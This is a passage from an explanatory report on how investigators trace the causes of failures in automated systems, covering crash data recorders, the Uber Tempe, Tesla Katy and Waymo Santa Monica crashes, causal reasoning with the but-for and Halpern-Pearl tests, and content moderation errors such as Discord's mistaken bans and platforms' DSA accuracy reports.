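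Manufacturers were supposed to meet the new standard by September 2027, but they objected that this meant redesigning hardware. The recorder keeps its latest readings in temporary memory, so if a crash cuts the power, it needs enough reserve power to copy 20 seconds of data to permanent storage. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) now requires a quarter of each large manufacturer's vehicles to comply from September 2028 and all of them from September 2031. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, opposed the delay, arguing that the change needed only a little more memory and minor software work.

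The longer recording doesn't help if nothing triggers the recorder, and a recorder can comply with Part 563 and still save nothing about a collision that kills a pedestrian. The rule defines an event as a crash that changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds, or that fires an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset. A person is too light to slow a car that much. If a two-tonne car hits a 60 kg pedestrian at 40 mph and carries them along, the car slows by only a little over 1 mph.

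Part 563 also doesn't require a record of whether a person or software was driving, but UN Regulation 157 does. That regulation came into force in January 2021 and covers automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for motorways. Each car must have a data storage system that logs when the automated system switches on or off, issues a takeover request to the driver, starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or has a severe failure. The log can show that a driver ignored a takeover request, but not what was on the road or why the system issued the request. Its times need only be accurate to within a second, so the order of two events close together may be uncertain.

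The first version of Regulation 157 limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow speeds up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 driver assistance. UN negotiators have drafted a general regulation for automated driving systems and planned to put it to a vote in June 2026. The draft would require manufacturers to make a documented case that a system is safe and to report on its performance in use.

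The United States isn't party to the agreement behind these UN regulations. A group at the engineering association IEEE urged NHTSA to adopt a standard for storing automated driving data, saying that such a record makes it possible to tell whether a person or the system was driving. The 2026 rule changed the timetable but not the required data. The lack of US recording rules also came up in the NTSB's investigation of crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver assistance system.

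Companies that develop automated driving keep much fuller logs of their own. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe had lidar, radar and cameras, and it recorded the objects its software detected as well as video of the road and the operator. The NTSB describes its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

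Logs like these can show the output of each stage, but the company chooses what to keep, and outsiders may need its help to read the files, which leads to disputes over access. If the software missed a pedestrian completely, they won't be on the list of detected objects. An investigator has to look for them in the raw images, if the company kept them, or in footage from somebody else's camera.

### Who was in control

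On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 reached the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, where traffic has to turn right. It went straight and hit a house at more than 70 mph, in a 30 mph zone, killing a woman inside. Local authorities first reported that Tesla's driver assistance was engaged (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB Investigators Confirm Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving System In Fatal Crash*). The driver also told police that the self-driving software was on (Condon, 2026, *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*).

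The preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirm that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is a Level 2 system despite its name. But data from the car showed that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent, and that this caused the car's speed. A record of only whether the system was on would have supported his account without showing the override.

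News reports claimed more than this evidence supports. The headline on Condon's article said that a human was steering the car, but an accelerator reading doesn't show who was steering. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* summarised the NTSB as saying that the driver caused the crash, but the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

The Next Web also reported that the driver told police he had passed out, and that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The pedal reading could have come from a deliberate push, a foot on the wrong pedal or the weight of an unconscious man's leg. Investigators would need other evidence, such as medical records and steering data, to determine which it was.

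In a Level 3 car, a similar reading could determine whether the driver or the manufacturer is responsible for a crash, whereas a Level 2 driver has to watch the road whatever the reading.

### From the logs to a cause

After establishing who was in control, an investigator can follow five steps to look for the reason the person or the software did the wrong thing.

The investigator first synchronises the logs. Cameras, sensors and phones have their own clocks, and at 45 mph an error of one second puts the car 20 metres from where it was. The investigator can line up the records by finding an event that appears in several of them, such as the impact, which shows as a jolt in the motion data and on video.

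The next step is to rebuild the timeline, including what both the people and the software were doing. Some of that evidence will come from outside the car. In the Tempe case, phone records showed that the operator was streaming a television show.

The investigator then compares the output of each stage with what was really there. This requires an independent account of the scene, drawn from video or measurements, because the software's own list of objects can't be checked against itself. The first stage to go wrong may not be the one to fix, because all detectors make some mistakes and the real fault may lie in a later stage that handles an ordinary mistake badly.

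Engineers test these suspicions by replay. They run the same software on the recorded sensor data and check that it makes the same mistake. Then they change one element, such as the label on an object, and run it again. If the altered software brakes, the car would have been in a different place from then on, so the recorded images no longer match what its cameras would have captured. The engineers then have to simulate the rest of the scene and make assumptions about how other people would have reacted.

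A replay can also test how a different driver would have handled the same situation. Waymo simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, replacing the original driver with either its own software or a model of an attentive human driver. According to The Robot Report, the software avoided 75 per cent of the collisions and the human model avoided 62 per cent. Waymo built both the software and the model, so somebody else needs to check these results.

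The last step is to look for organisational causes. If a replay reveals a bad rule in the software, the investigator still has to find out from documents and interviews why somebody wrote the rule, why testing didn't catch it and who approved the car for the road.

### When two faults are each enough

Changing one element and replaying the crash is a form of the but-for test, which courts also use. An event is a but-for cause of a crash if the crash would not have happened without it. When two faults were each sufficient to cause the crash, neither counts as a cause under the test, because removing just one would not have prevented the crash.

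Suppose a car brakes only if both its camera and its lidar report an obstacle, a rule its designers chose in order to reduce false alarms. Both sensors fail to detect a stationary lorry, and the car hits it. If engineers replay the crash and correct only one sensor's mistake, the car still hits the lorry because the other sensor missed it. According to the but-for test, neither mistake caused the crash.

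The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by letting the investigator change the surrounding circumstances first. They describe a situation with variables and equations. Let C be 1 if the camera misses the lorry and 0 if it doesn't, let L be the same for the lidar, and let X be 1 if the car crashes. One miss is enough for a crash, so

X = max(C, L).

In the actual crash, C and L were both 1. Changing C to 0 leaves X at 1, which is why the but-for test fails. Under Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition, the investigator may set L to 0, as if the lidar had worked. The car then crashes if the camera misses the lorry and doesn't crash otherwise, so X depends on C and the camera's miss was a cause. By the same reasoning, the lidar's miss was also a cause.

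The full definition has three conditions. First, the suspected cause and the crash must both have happened. Second, there must be some setting of the other variables in which removing the suspected cause would prevent the crash. Third, the cause must not include anything unnecessary. The second condition is restricted because an investigator could otherwise count almost anything as a cause by imagining the right circumstances. The restriction is that, with the suspected cause in place, the crash must still happen even if the investigator returns any of the altered variables to their actual values.

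Halpern revised the definition in 2015 so that an investigator may hold other variables only at their actual values. Under this version, the two misses together are the cause of the crash, and each miss is part of that cause. The two versions classify each miss differently, but neither implies that the misses were irrelevant to the crash.

A fault may have contributed to a crash even if the car still crashes in a replay without that fault. The engineer should therefore repeat the replay with other suspected faults removed as well. Ten suspected faults give 1,024 combinations, so someone has to choose which to try. The result also depends on whether the equations describe the system correctly.

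The definition doesn't rank causes by importance. Halpern and Hana Chockler proposed scoring each fault as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the crash depends on that fault. Each miss in the example scores one half, because the investigator has to correct one other fault first. The score measures only how much the outcome depended on a fault, so a manager's decision to ignore a warning and an unforeseeable sensor failure could score the same.

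### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe where there was no crosswalk. Uber's test car, a modified Volvo, was approaching in the right-hand lane at the speed limit of 45 mph. Its automated driving system was on, and an operator was in the driver's seat to supervise it.

The timeline below comes from the NTSB, except the entries for 1.5 and 0.2 seconds, which come from *Blind Spot*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

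| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | Its classification of her changes several times, including to an unknown object and a bicycle |
| 1.5 | She is partly in the car's lane. The system treats her as stationary and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent |
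| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The system alerts the operator that it is starting to slow the car |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The system detected Herzberg when the car was more than 100 metres away, and firm braking can stop a car travelling at its speed in about 30 metres. But the NTSB found that the system never correctly predicted her path. The software estimated an object's direction partly from its previous positions, and *Blind Spot* explains that the system reset its tracking every time it reclassified her. It then treated her as a new object with no history of movement.

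The changing labels would have mattered much less if the software had kept Herzberg's earlier positions, which would have shown an object crossing towards the car's lane, whatever its label. An engineer who looked for the first wrong output would have found the classifier and might have tried to improve it. That could have helped Herzberg, but the rule that discarded earlier positions would still have affected the next object that was hard to classify.

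Uber had also restricted the car's braking. When the system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and the operator could take over. Uber added the delay because false alarms might otherwise have made the car brake violently. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system was designed not to brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact, and left that braking to the operator.

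Simple arithmetic suggests that this restriction made the crash much worse. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 21 metres from Herzberg and travelling at roughly 40 mph. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared from that moment, it would have hit her at around 10 mph. If the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to work, it would have hit her at about 22 mph. A small delay changes the estimate considerably, but both speeds are well below the actual impact speed of 39 mph.

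The car had been slowing gradually before the crash because, according to the NTSB, it was approaching a planned right turn. An investigator who had only a record of the car's speed could have mistaken the slowing for a response to Herzberg. A recorder that kept only the last five seconds before the crash would also have missed the moment when the system first detected her.

The operator was the main safeguard against these faults. Uber had set Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking to turn off whenever its system was driving, and had not fully replaced them. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid hitting Herzberg or at least reduce the impact.

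Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is plausible, but Uber wrote the software after the crash, knowing what it had to handle. Replaying the crash doesn't show how the software would cope with a different pedestrian, or how often it would brake unnecessarily, the problem that had led Uber to restrict braking.

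If the replay and the NTSB's conclusion are both right, the software's failure and the operator's were each a but-for cause of Herzberg's death. Better software would have saved her even with a distracted operator, and an attentive operator would probably have saved her despite the software. In the lorry example, by contrast, correcting one fault made no difference.

The but-for test therefore can't explain why the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. That ranking is a judgement, and the NTSB's own findings give reasons to question it. They describe her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works, so Uber could have expected it. The company had cameras it could have used to check on its operators, but it rarely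 did so.

Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A second operator might have noticed the first looking at her phone. Fortune noted that other companies, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two operators, and that Uber's self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB blamed an inadequate safety culture for Uber's failings in assessing risk, overseeing operators and countering complacency, all three of which contributed to the crash.

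Other factors were unrelated to Uber. The NTSB cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside the crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The median she crossed from had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a path, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

The legal outcome was narrower than these findings. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so no civil trial determined its share of the responsibility. The NTSB's report could not settle this either, because the agency doesn't assign fault and US law bars its reports as evidence in claims for damages.

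### The collision in Santa Monica

In Tempe the car had several seconds to respond to someone it had already detected. The Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica had much less time, and the argument since has been about how it was driving before she appeared. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) compares the car's impact speed of under 6 mph, after braking from 17 mph, with the roughly 14 mph at which a model estimated an attentive human driver would have hit her.

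Waymo didn't name the model in the announcement, but the description fits NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Waymo (2022) presented its framework for modelling such a driver's response time as a way to compare automated driving with human driving. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the response time is a linear function of the ramp-up time, which is roughly how long a danger takes to become apparent:

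response time = a + b × ramp-up time.

Waymo fitted the function to human drivers who had their eyes on the road. It can make the model stricter by changing the parameter *a*, which is much like choosing a faster or slower percentile of drivers. Once the modelled driver responds, the braking force rises at a constant rate to a maximum, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023).

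At this distance, the result depends heavily on the response time chosen for the modelled human. If the car and the modelled human both brake at 8 metres per second squared, the car has to start braking only about a quarter of a second earlier to hit the child at 6 mph instead of 14. Human response times vary by much more than that. *I Know You Can't See Me* (2021) gives a typical range of 0.8 to 2.5 seconds. Waymo's model represents an attentive driver, which is a harder comparison for its car than an average driver would be, but a slightly different response time would change the 14 mph figure.

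A more important assumption is that the human would have been driving at 17 mph when the child appeared. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, questions this assumption. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that models like NIEON measure how well a driver reacts to a visible danger and leave out whether the driver should already have been more cautious. He thinks a careful driver would expect a child to run out from between cars when parents are dropping off children at a school. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he added that such a driver might have taken another route.

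Koopman's point has a large effect on the calculated impact speeds. When a car brakes at a constant rate over a given distance, the square of its speed falls by a fixed amount. For Waymo's car that amount was at least 17² − 6², or 253. A car braking equally hard from the same place at 15 mph would therefore have stopped before reaching the child, since 15² is only 225. The modelled human started braking later, so the square of the speed fell by only 17² − 14², or 93. The same human approaching at 10 mph would have hit the child at under 3 mph, or not at all.

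This calculation also assumes that the slower car would have been in the same place when the child came into view. A car that had been slower all along the street would have been further back, and the child might have crossed before it arrived. Even so, the calculation shows that driving a few miles an hour slower could have made up for much slower reactions.

Research on hidden road users also supports Koopman. *I Know You Can't See Me* examined 80 simulated collisions in which an obstruction hid the vehicles from each other. The vehicles became visible an average of 1.65 seconds before impact, which left a driver with average reactions 0.15 to 0.35 seconds to brake or swerve. In nearly all of the collisions, a vehicle was turning left across oncoming traffic, so the times don't transfer directly to a child on foot. But they show why a driver has to slow down before a hidden road user appears.

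NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentioned a double-parked SUV, a detail investigators have since corrected. According to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (March 2026), the nine-year-old got out of the last of five cars waiting at a stop sign in the opposite lane. She then went around the front of that car and crossed quickly between it and the SUV ahead. A school surveillance camera recorded the line of cars, so investigators didn't have to rely on Waymo's footage alone.

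The NTSB also found that the collision happened in a 25 mph school zone. Waymo's car was travelling well below that speed, so Koopman's description of a robot driver travelling at the posted limit doesn't fit this case. But a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet before the point of impact, a distance a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. The car may have been accelerating out of the slower zone just before the child appeared, or it may already have been exceeding 15 mph inside that zone.

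The car hit the child near its right headlight. She had come from the queue on the car's left, so she was almost out of its path. If the car had arrived a fraction of a second later, it might have missed her, which is another reason to treat any single simulated outcome with caution.

Waymo has since published a model that researchers could use to test Koopman's objection. Waymo (2026) says that its Reference Driver, or ReD, can represent a competent driver who anticipates a risk and avoids getting into a conflict, as well as one who brakes or swerves at the last moment. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind ReD. Four of its seven authors work for Waymo and three for Delft University of Technology. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so independent researchers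 could run the Santa Monica approach through it if they had the data from the car.

Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video so people can see what the child was doing beforehand. The software's logs from the previous few seconds may be more useful for judging whether it was cautious enough. They should show whether it had detected the children, the crossing guard and the queue, and whether it had planned a lower speed because of any of them. NHTSA is examining whether the system keeps to speed limits, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

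## How a moderation error is recorded and traced to its cause

A wrongful removal should be easier to reproduce than a crash. An engineer who replays a crash has to guess how other road users would have reacted, but a moderation system works from a fixed input, so the same software should give the same post the same match or score. To reproduce the result, the platform must have kept the post and the version of the software that processed it. It also needs a record of what its staff and its other systems did next, because the error may have begun in one of those later steps.

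### What a platform has to keep

To rebuild a single decision, an investigator inside the platform needs most of the following.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The post as it stood, with its language, date and surrounding conversation | Whether it broke a rule at all |
| For a match, the bank entry and how close the match was | Whether the entry was wrong or the match too loose |
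| For a classifier, the score and the model version | Whether the model misjudged the post, and whether a newer version still does |
| The threshold, and the action attached to it | Whether someone set the system to act on weak evidence |
| The version of the rule in force | Whether the post broke the rule as it then stood |
| Each reviewer's decision, its time, and what the reviewer could see | Whether a person made or repeated the mistake |
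| The penalty, and what triggered it | Whether the penalty followed from the decision |
| The notice to the user | What the user knew when deciding whether to appeal |
| Any reversal, with the reason for it | Whether the platform was admitting a mistake |

The last row is easy to neglect. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, warns that a table of restored posts without complete reasons for their restoration can mix successful appeals with posts restored in bulk after the platform withdrew a faulty classifier. Counting every row would then overstate the number of successful appeals.

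If a large language model made the decision, the platform also needs the exact instructions it gave the model. The model may answer differently when run again, so a single rerun can't establish what happened.

To keep all this, the platform has to store posts that it has told users it removed, and some of them are private or illegal to hold. For the worst material, it may have to rely on a hash and a reviewer's label, in which case nobody can later check the label against the picture.

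### What outsiders can see

Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform must justify each moderation action by citing a law or its own terms, according to *From Reports to Reality* (2025). The affected user sees this statement of reasons, but it can still be vague about how the platform found the post. When Tumblr banned a group of users in 2026, its emails to some of them left unclear whether software was involved, saying that "automated means may have been used to identify the content at issue."

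Platforms also send their statements of reasons to a public EU database. For *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected all 630 million statements that eight large platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. Each entry describes an action, including its grounds and whether software detected the post or made the decision. But nobody can link an entry to a particular post, so outsiders can count removals but can't check whether any of them was right.

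The entries are also unreliable about automation. X marked almost every action as free of automation, yet recorded acting on practically all the posts on the day they appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their periodic transparency reports, yet marked none of their database entries as fully automated. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already pointed out the same contradiction, and introducing a common reporting format hasn't removed it.

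The totals also differ. YouTube's report lists about 30 million actions it took on its own initiative against user content for breaking its terms, while the database holds about 170,000. Trujillo and colleagues can't say which figure is closer to the truth, because the gap could come from an error or from a different way of counting.

### Sorting errors by source

An investigator who has the internal records can usually place an error in one of seven groups. Errors in each group need a different repair and tend to leave a distinct sign.

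| Source of the error | Sign |
|---|---|
| Bad entry in the matching bank | Many removals trace to one entry, the images really are the same, and most appeals succeed |
| Loose match | The entry is rightly prohibited, but a person can see that the removed image is a different picture |
| Misclassification | The model gives acceptable posts high scores, and the posts share a word, dialect or subject |
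| Badly set threshold | Wrongful removals bunch just above the threshold, or jump when someone changes it |
| Unclear rule | Trained reviewers who see the same post separately disagree about it |
| Reviewer's mistake | Other reviewers agree with each other, and the errors cluster around one person, shift or language |
| Workflow bug | The decision on file and the action taken don't agree |

The workflow test should come first because it takes the least work. It only requires comparing two fields in the platform's own records, without judging the post. For a match, the next step is to compare the two images side by side. Testing for an unclear rule takes more work, since several people have to review the same posts without seeing each other's answers.

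Engineers can seldom tell from one wrongful removal whether the threshold was set badly or the model misclassified the post. Suppose a platform removes posts that score above 0.90, and an acceptable post scores 0.91. The score may reflect reasonable uncertainty about a borderline post that the platform should have sent to a reviewer. But if hundreds of acceptable posts score 0.99, raising the threshold won't help much, and the engineers have to examine the model.

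A single case can also belong in several rows. In the Colombian police cartoon case, a reviewer's mistake put a bad entry in the bank. Meta also changed its account of which rule the cartoon broke, which suggests that the rules were unclear as well.

### Discord's mistaken bans

In early July 2026, users of the messaging service Discord complained that it had banned them for posting pictures of chessboards, Minecraft inventories and other grids. Discord's chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, apologised. He said that a bug had wrongly banned about 200 users over grid-like images that weekend and about 8,000 more since May over other harmless images, according to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026).

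Discord explained the failure in a thread on X, which a forum user, donn (2026), in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, reposted. On Discord's account, the failure had four steps:

1. Software compared an uploaded image with known harmful material and found a match that wasn't real.
2. The system should then have paused the user's uploads until a member of staff had looked at the image. Because of the bug, it banned the account.
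3. Staff reviewed the image and cleared the user.
4. The same bug prevented the system from lifting the ban automatically.

#### How a chessboard can match something else

Discord didn't name its matching method or the material the images matched. Many platforms use perceptual hashing, which gives similar images similar hashes so that a resized or compressed copy still matches. PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) describes the usual steps, following the UK communications regulator Ofcom. The software turns the image grey, shrinks it, divides it into squares and gives each square a value based on whether it is brighter or darker than its neighbours.

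Most of the picture's detail is gone by then, so a chessboard and an unrelated photograph with a regular pattern of light and dark could end up with similar values. That would explain the grids, though this is a guess about Discord's system.

The number of false matches depends on how much difference between hashes the platform tolerates and how many entries it checks. Suppose, with invented figures, that each hash is 64 ones and zeros and that two hashes match if they differ in no more than 10 places. Two random hashes will match about once in 100 million comparisons. If the bank holds a million entries, the software makes a million comparisons for every upload, so about one upload in a hundred will match by chance. If the platform tolerates only five differences, about one upload in two million will match by chance, but the software will miss more cropped or altered copies of prohibited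 images.

Real hashes aren't random. Plain or repetitive images tend to look alike once the software has shrunk them, so they produce more false matches than this calculation suggests. Discord acknowledged that its matching can produce false positives and presented human review as the safeguard.

#### Whether anyone reviewed the images

Several reports say that nobody reviewed the flagged images. The software-generated summary in OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026) says that the images bypassed human review. PhotographyTalk's *Discord Wrongly Banned 8,200 Users Over Grid Images* (2026) also describes a bug bypassing review. But Discord said that its staff had reviewed and cleared the accounts, and that the bans stayed in place anyway.

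Discord's thread is also inconsistent on this point. Discord says there that staff always review flagged content "before any action is taken", but the bug imposed the ban before the review. The review therefore came too late to serve its stated purpose. "Bypassed" is a fair description of that failure, but it's misleading if readers take it to mean that no person ever saw the images.

In *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026), Windows Central found it hard to imagine a reviewer deciding that a Minecraft inventory deserved a ban. Discord didn't claim that a reviewer had done so. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that the reviews took place, but the times of each flag, ban and review would show whether they did.

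Discord's claim that it has restored every account is also disputed. Windows Central pointed to a note contradicting the claim, which X users had attached to Discord's post. LevelUp's *Discord Unknowingly Banned Thousands of Users for Weeks* cites people in the comments who said they still couldn't get in, though some may have lost their accounts for other reasons.

#### Why it took two months to notice

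The bug affected about 200 accounts over the weekend that drew attention to it, or about 100 a day, which was not unusually many. Discord put the earlier total at about 8,200 accounts between May and the end of the previous week, which is nearly 130 a day even if the bug began on May 1. People noticed it that weekend because the pictures now had something obvious in common, and they could compare notes about grids. Someone banned over an ordinary holiday photograph had no reason to think that others were in the same position.

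Discord could have found the bug within days by counting the accounts that its staff had cleared but that were still banned. That number should be close to zero, and any steady rise in it means that decisions aren't taking effect. The overall number of bans might not have revealed the bug, because it affected so few users. Windows Central put Discord's audience at more than 200 million people a month, so roughly one in 24,000 were affected.

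The two kinds of fault also need separate repairs. With better matching, fewer harmless images would have set off the process, but anyone whose image produced a false match would still have lost their account. With the bug fixed, a false match pauses the user's uploads but does not remove their account. Discord said it had fixed the bug and promised better safeguards, but did not say it had changed the matching.

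### Why a low error rate still produces many errors

In the earlier example, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of acceptable posts removed more acceptable posts than violations. The same can happen at a tenth of that error rate if violations are rarer. Suppose a platform receives a billion posts, and one in a thousand breaks a rule. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the acceptable posts.

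| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Acceptable | 999,000 | 998,001,000 | 999,000,000 |

More than half of the flags are wrong, although the classifier is right about 999 of every 1,000 acceptable posts.

In the same table, precision, the share of flagged posts that really break a rule, is 48.7 per cent. Recall, the share of violations that the classifier catches, is 95 per cent. Accuracy, the share of all posts that it gets right, is 99.895 per cent. Accuracy alone is almost useless for judging a system that looks for something rare, because a system that never flagged anything would be wrong only about the violations and would score slightly higher, at 99.9 per cent.

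To reach 95 per cent precision at the same recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 50,000 acceptable posts, or one in 20,000. The platform could instead accept a lower recall or send doubtful posts to reviewers, but review costs money and delays the removal of real violations.

The same effect appears in TikTok's figures for real posts. According to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, the company removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, about 0.5 per cent of all uploads. It later reinstated 8.36 million of them, which is one in 21 of the videos removed and about one in 4,200 of the roughly 35 billion uploaded.

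Agarwal and colleagues argue that reinstatements are useful as a minimum count of mistaken removals, even though many people never appeal. If a platform reverses 47,000 of a million removals after looking at the same evidence under the same rule, then at least 47,000 were wrong by its own standard, even if the people who appealed were unrepresentative. If the platform had promised that no more than 3 per cent of its removals would be wrong, it would have broken that promise.

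Some reversals are themselves mistakes or acts of goodwill, but the conclusion in this example would fail only if the platform were wrong about more than 36 per cent of the appeals it granted. The method can't show that a platform is doing well, because a platform that refuses more appeals will have fewer reversals without making fewer mistakes.

### Errors by language and group

An overall error rate can hide a much higher one for some users. In the best-known example, Meta's software for detecting terrorist content incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77 per cent of the time, according to *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group. The figure comes from internal Meta documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked.

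The wording doesn't specify what the 77 per cent is a share of. It is probably the share of posts picked out by the software that were acceptable, which would be a precision of 23 per cent. If Meta had deleted 77 per cent of all nonviolent Arabic posts, little would have been left. In an earlier post, EFF dated the document to 2020 and said that the software incorrectly flagged posts, which isn't the same as deleting them. The figure is six years old and doesn't describe Meta's current systems.

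Even if precision was that low, the software may not have been worse at Arabic than at English. If only about three posts in 10,000 broke the rule, the classifier in the billion-post example would be wrong in 77 per cent of its flags, and terrorist content may well be that rare. To show that a model performs worse in one language, a researcher has to compare how often it flags acceptable posts and misses violations in each. Whatever its cause, the low precision harmed the people whose posts were wrongly removed.

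Poor labeling is another reason to expect worse results in some languages. EFF cites a 2025 report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili. Companies had hired few annotators who spoke those languages. Engineers use labels both to train a model and to test it, so if the labels treat a harmless phrase as a threat, the model will learn the mistake and the test will count it as correct.

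Appeals may not reveal this kind of error. Agarwal and colleagues point out that if the software, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all apply the same wrong reading of a policy, the platform will grant few appeals and measure high precision. Their point is about policy, but reviewers who don't know a dialect could produce the same result.

#### Tumblr's bans

People complained to The Verge that the Tumblr bans fell disproportionately on trans women. Chenda Ngak, head of communications at Tumblr's parent company Automattic, said that many of the bans were mistakes and that the company had reversed them and disabled the system responsible. She said the wrongly flagged users included but weren't limited to "members of the trans community".

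According to that reply, the errors didn't affect only trans people, but it leaves open whether trans people were more likely than others to be banned by mistake. Complaints to a news site can't be used to measure this, because people who suspect discrimination have more reason to write in. Measuring it would require comparing the share of trans women whom Tumblr wrongly banned with the share of other users it wrongly banned, and Tumblr may not know which of its users are trans.

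Engineers can test the classifier without knowing anything about the users. They can take acceptable posts, change only the words that refer to a group, and see whether the scores change. If "trans" raises the score of an ordinary sentence and "tall" doesn't, the fault is in the classifier. The test wouldn't detect a problem with another source, such as hostile users repeatedly reporting the same people.

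#### Language models as moderators

Platforms have begun to use large language models to moderate content, partly because they handle context better than older classifiers. People discuss how these models' mistakes vary by language with more confidence than the evidence supports. Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks*, a summary of a panel discussion, reports that multilingual models perform poorly in languages with little training data. The panellists also gave examples of software removing too much content in Arabic while missing hate speech in Hebrew, for which there was no suitable classifier.

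The Oversight Board likewise warns in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* that a platform that handles a language poorly can remove too much or too little content. The Board wants platforms to keep evaluating their systems for the users most at risk.

These informed judgements fit what is known about older systems, but they aren't error rates. A useful measurement would test a model on comparable posts in several languages, with fluent speakers independently deciding which posts break the rule. Translating English posts would be cheaper but would miss much of the difficulty, because slang and insults seldom translate well.

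### What platforms report about their accuracy

Article 15 of the DSA requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Each platform chose its own format until recently, when the EU imposed a common template. Platforms must now report the accuracy, precision and recall of automatic removals and describe how they calculated these figures. They had to publish the first reports in this format by late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

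The table gives the overall figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected for the second half of 2025. The last column is calculated from the other three to show what kind of posts each platform tested.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested items that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | At most about 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | At most about 2% |
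| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 3 to 11% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 63 to 86% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | No possible value |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | About 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | About 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | About 59% |

The calculation works as follows for TikTok. With a recall of 0.938, the software misses 62 of every 1,000 violations and catches 938. With a precision of 0.976, it wrongly removes about 23 acceptable items along with those 938. That makes 85 errors for every 1,000 violations. But an accuracy of 0.918 means 82 errors for every 1,000 items tested, so about 964 of those items must have been violations. In general, if A is accuracy, P precision and R recall, the share is

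(1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P).

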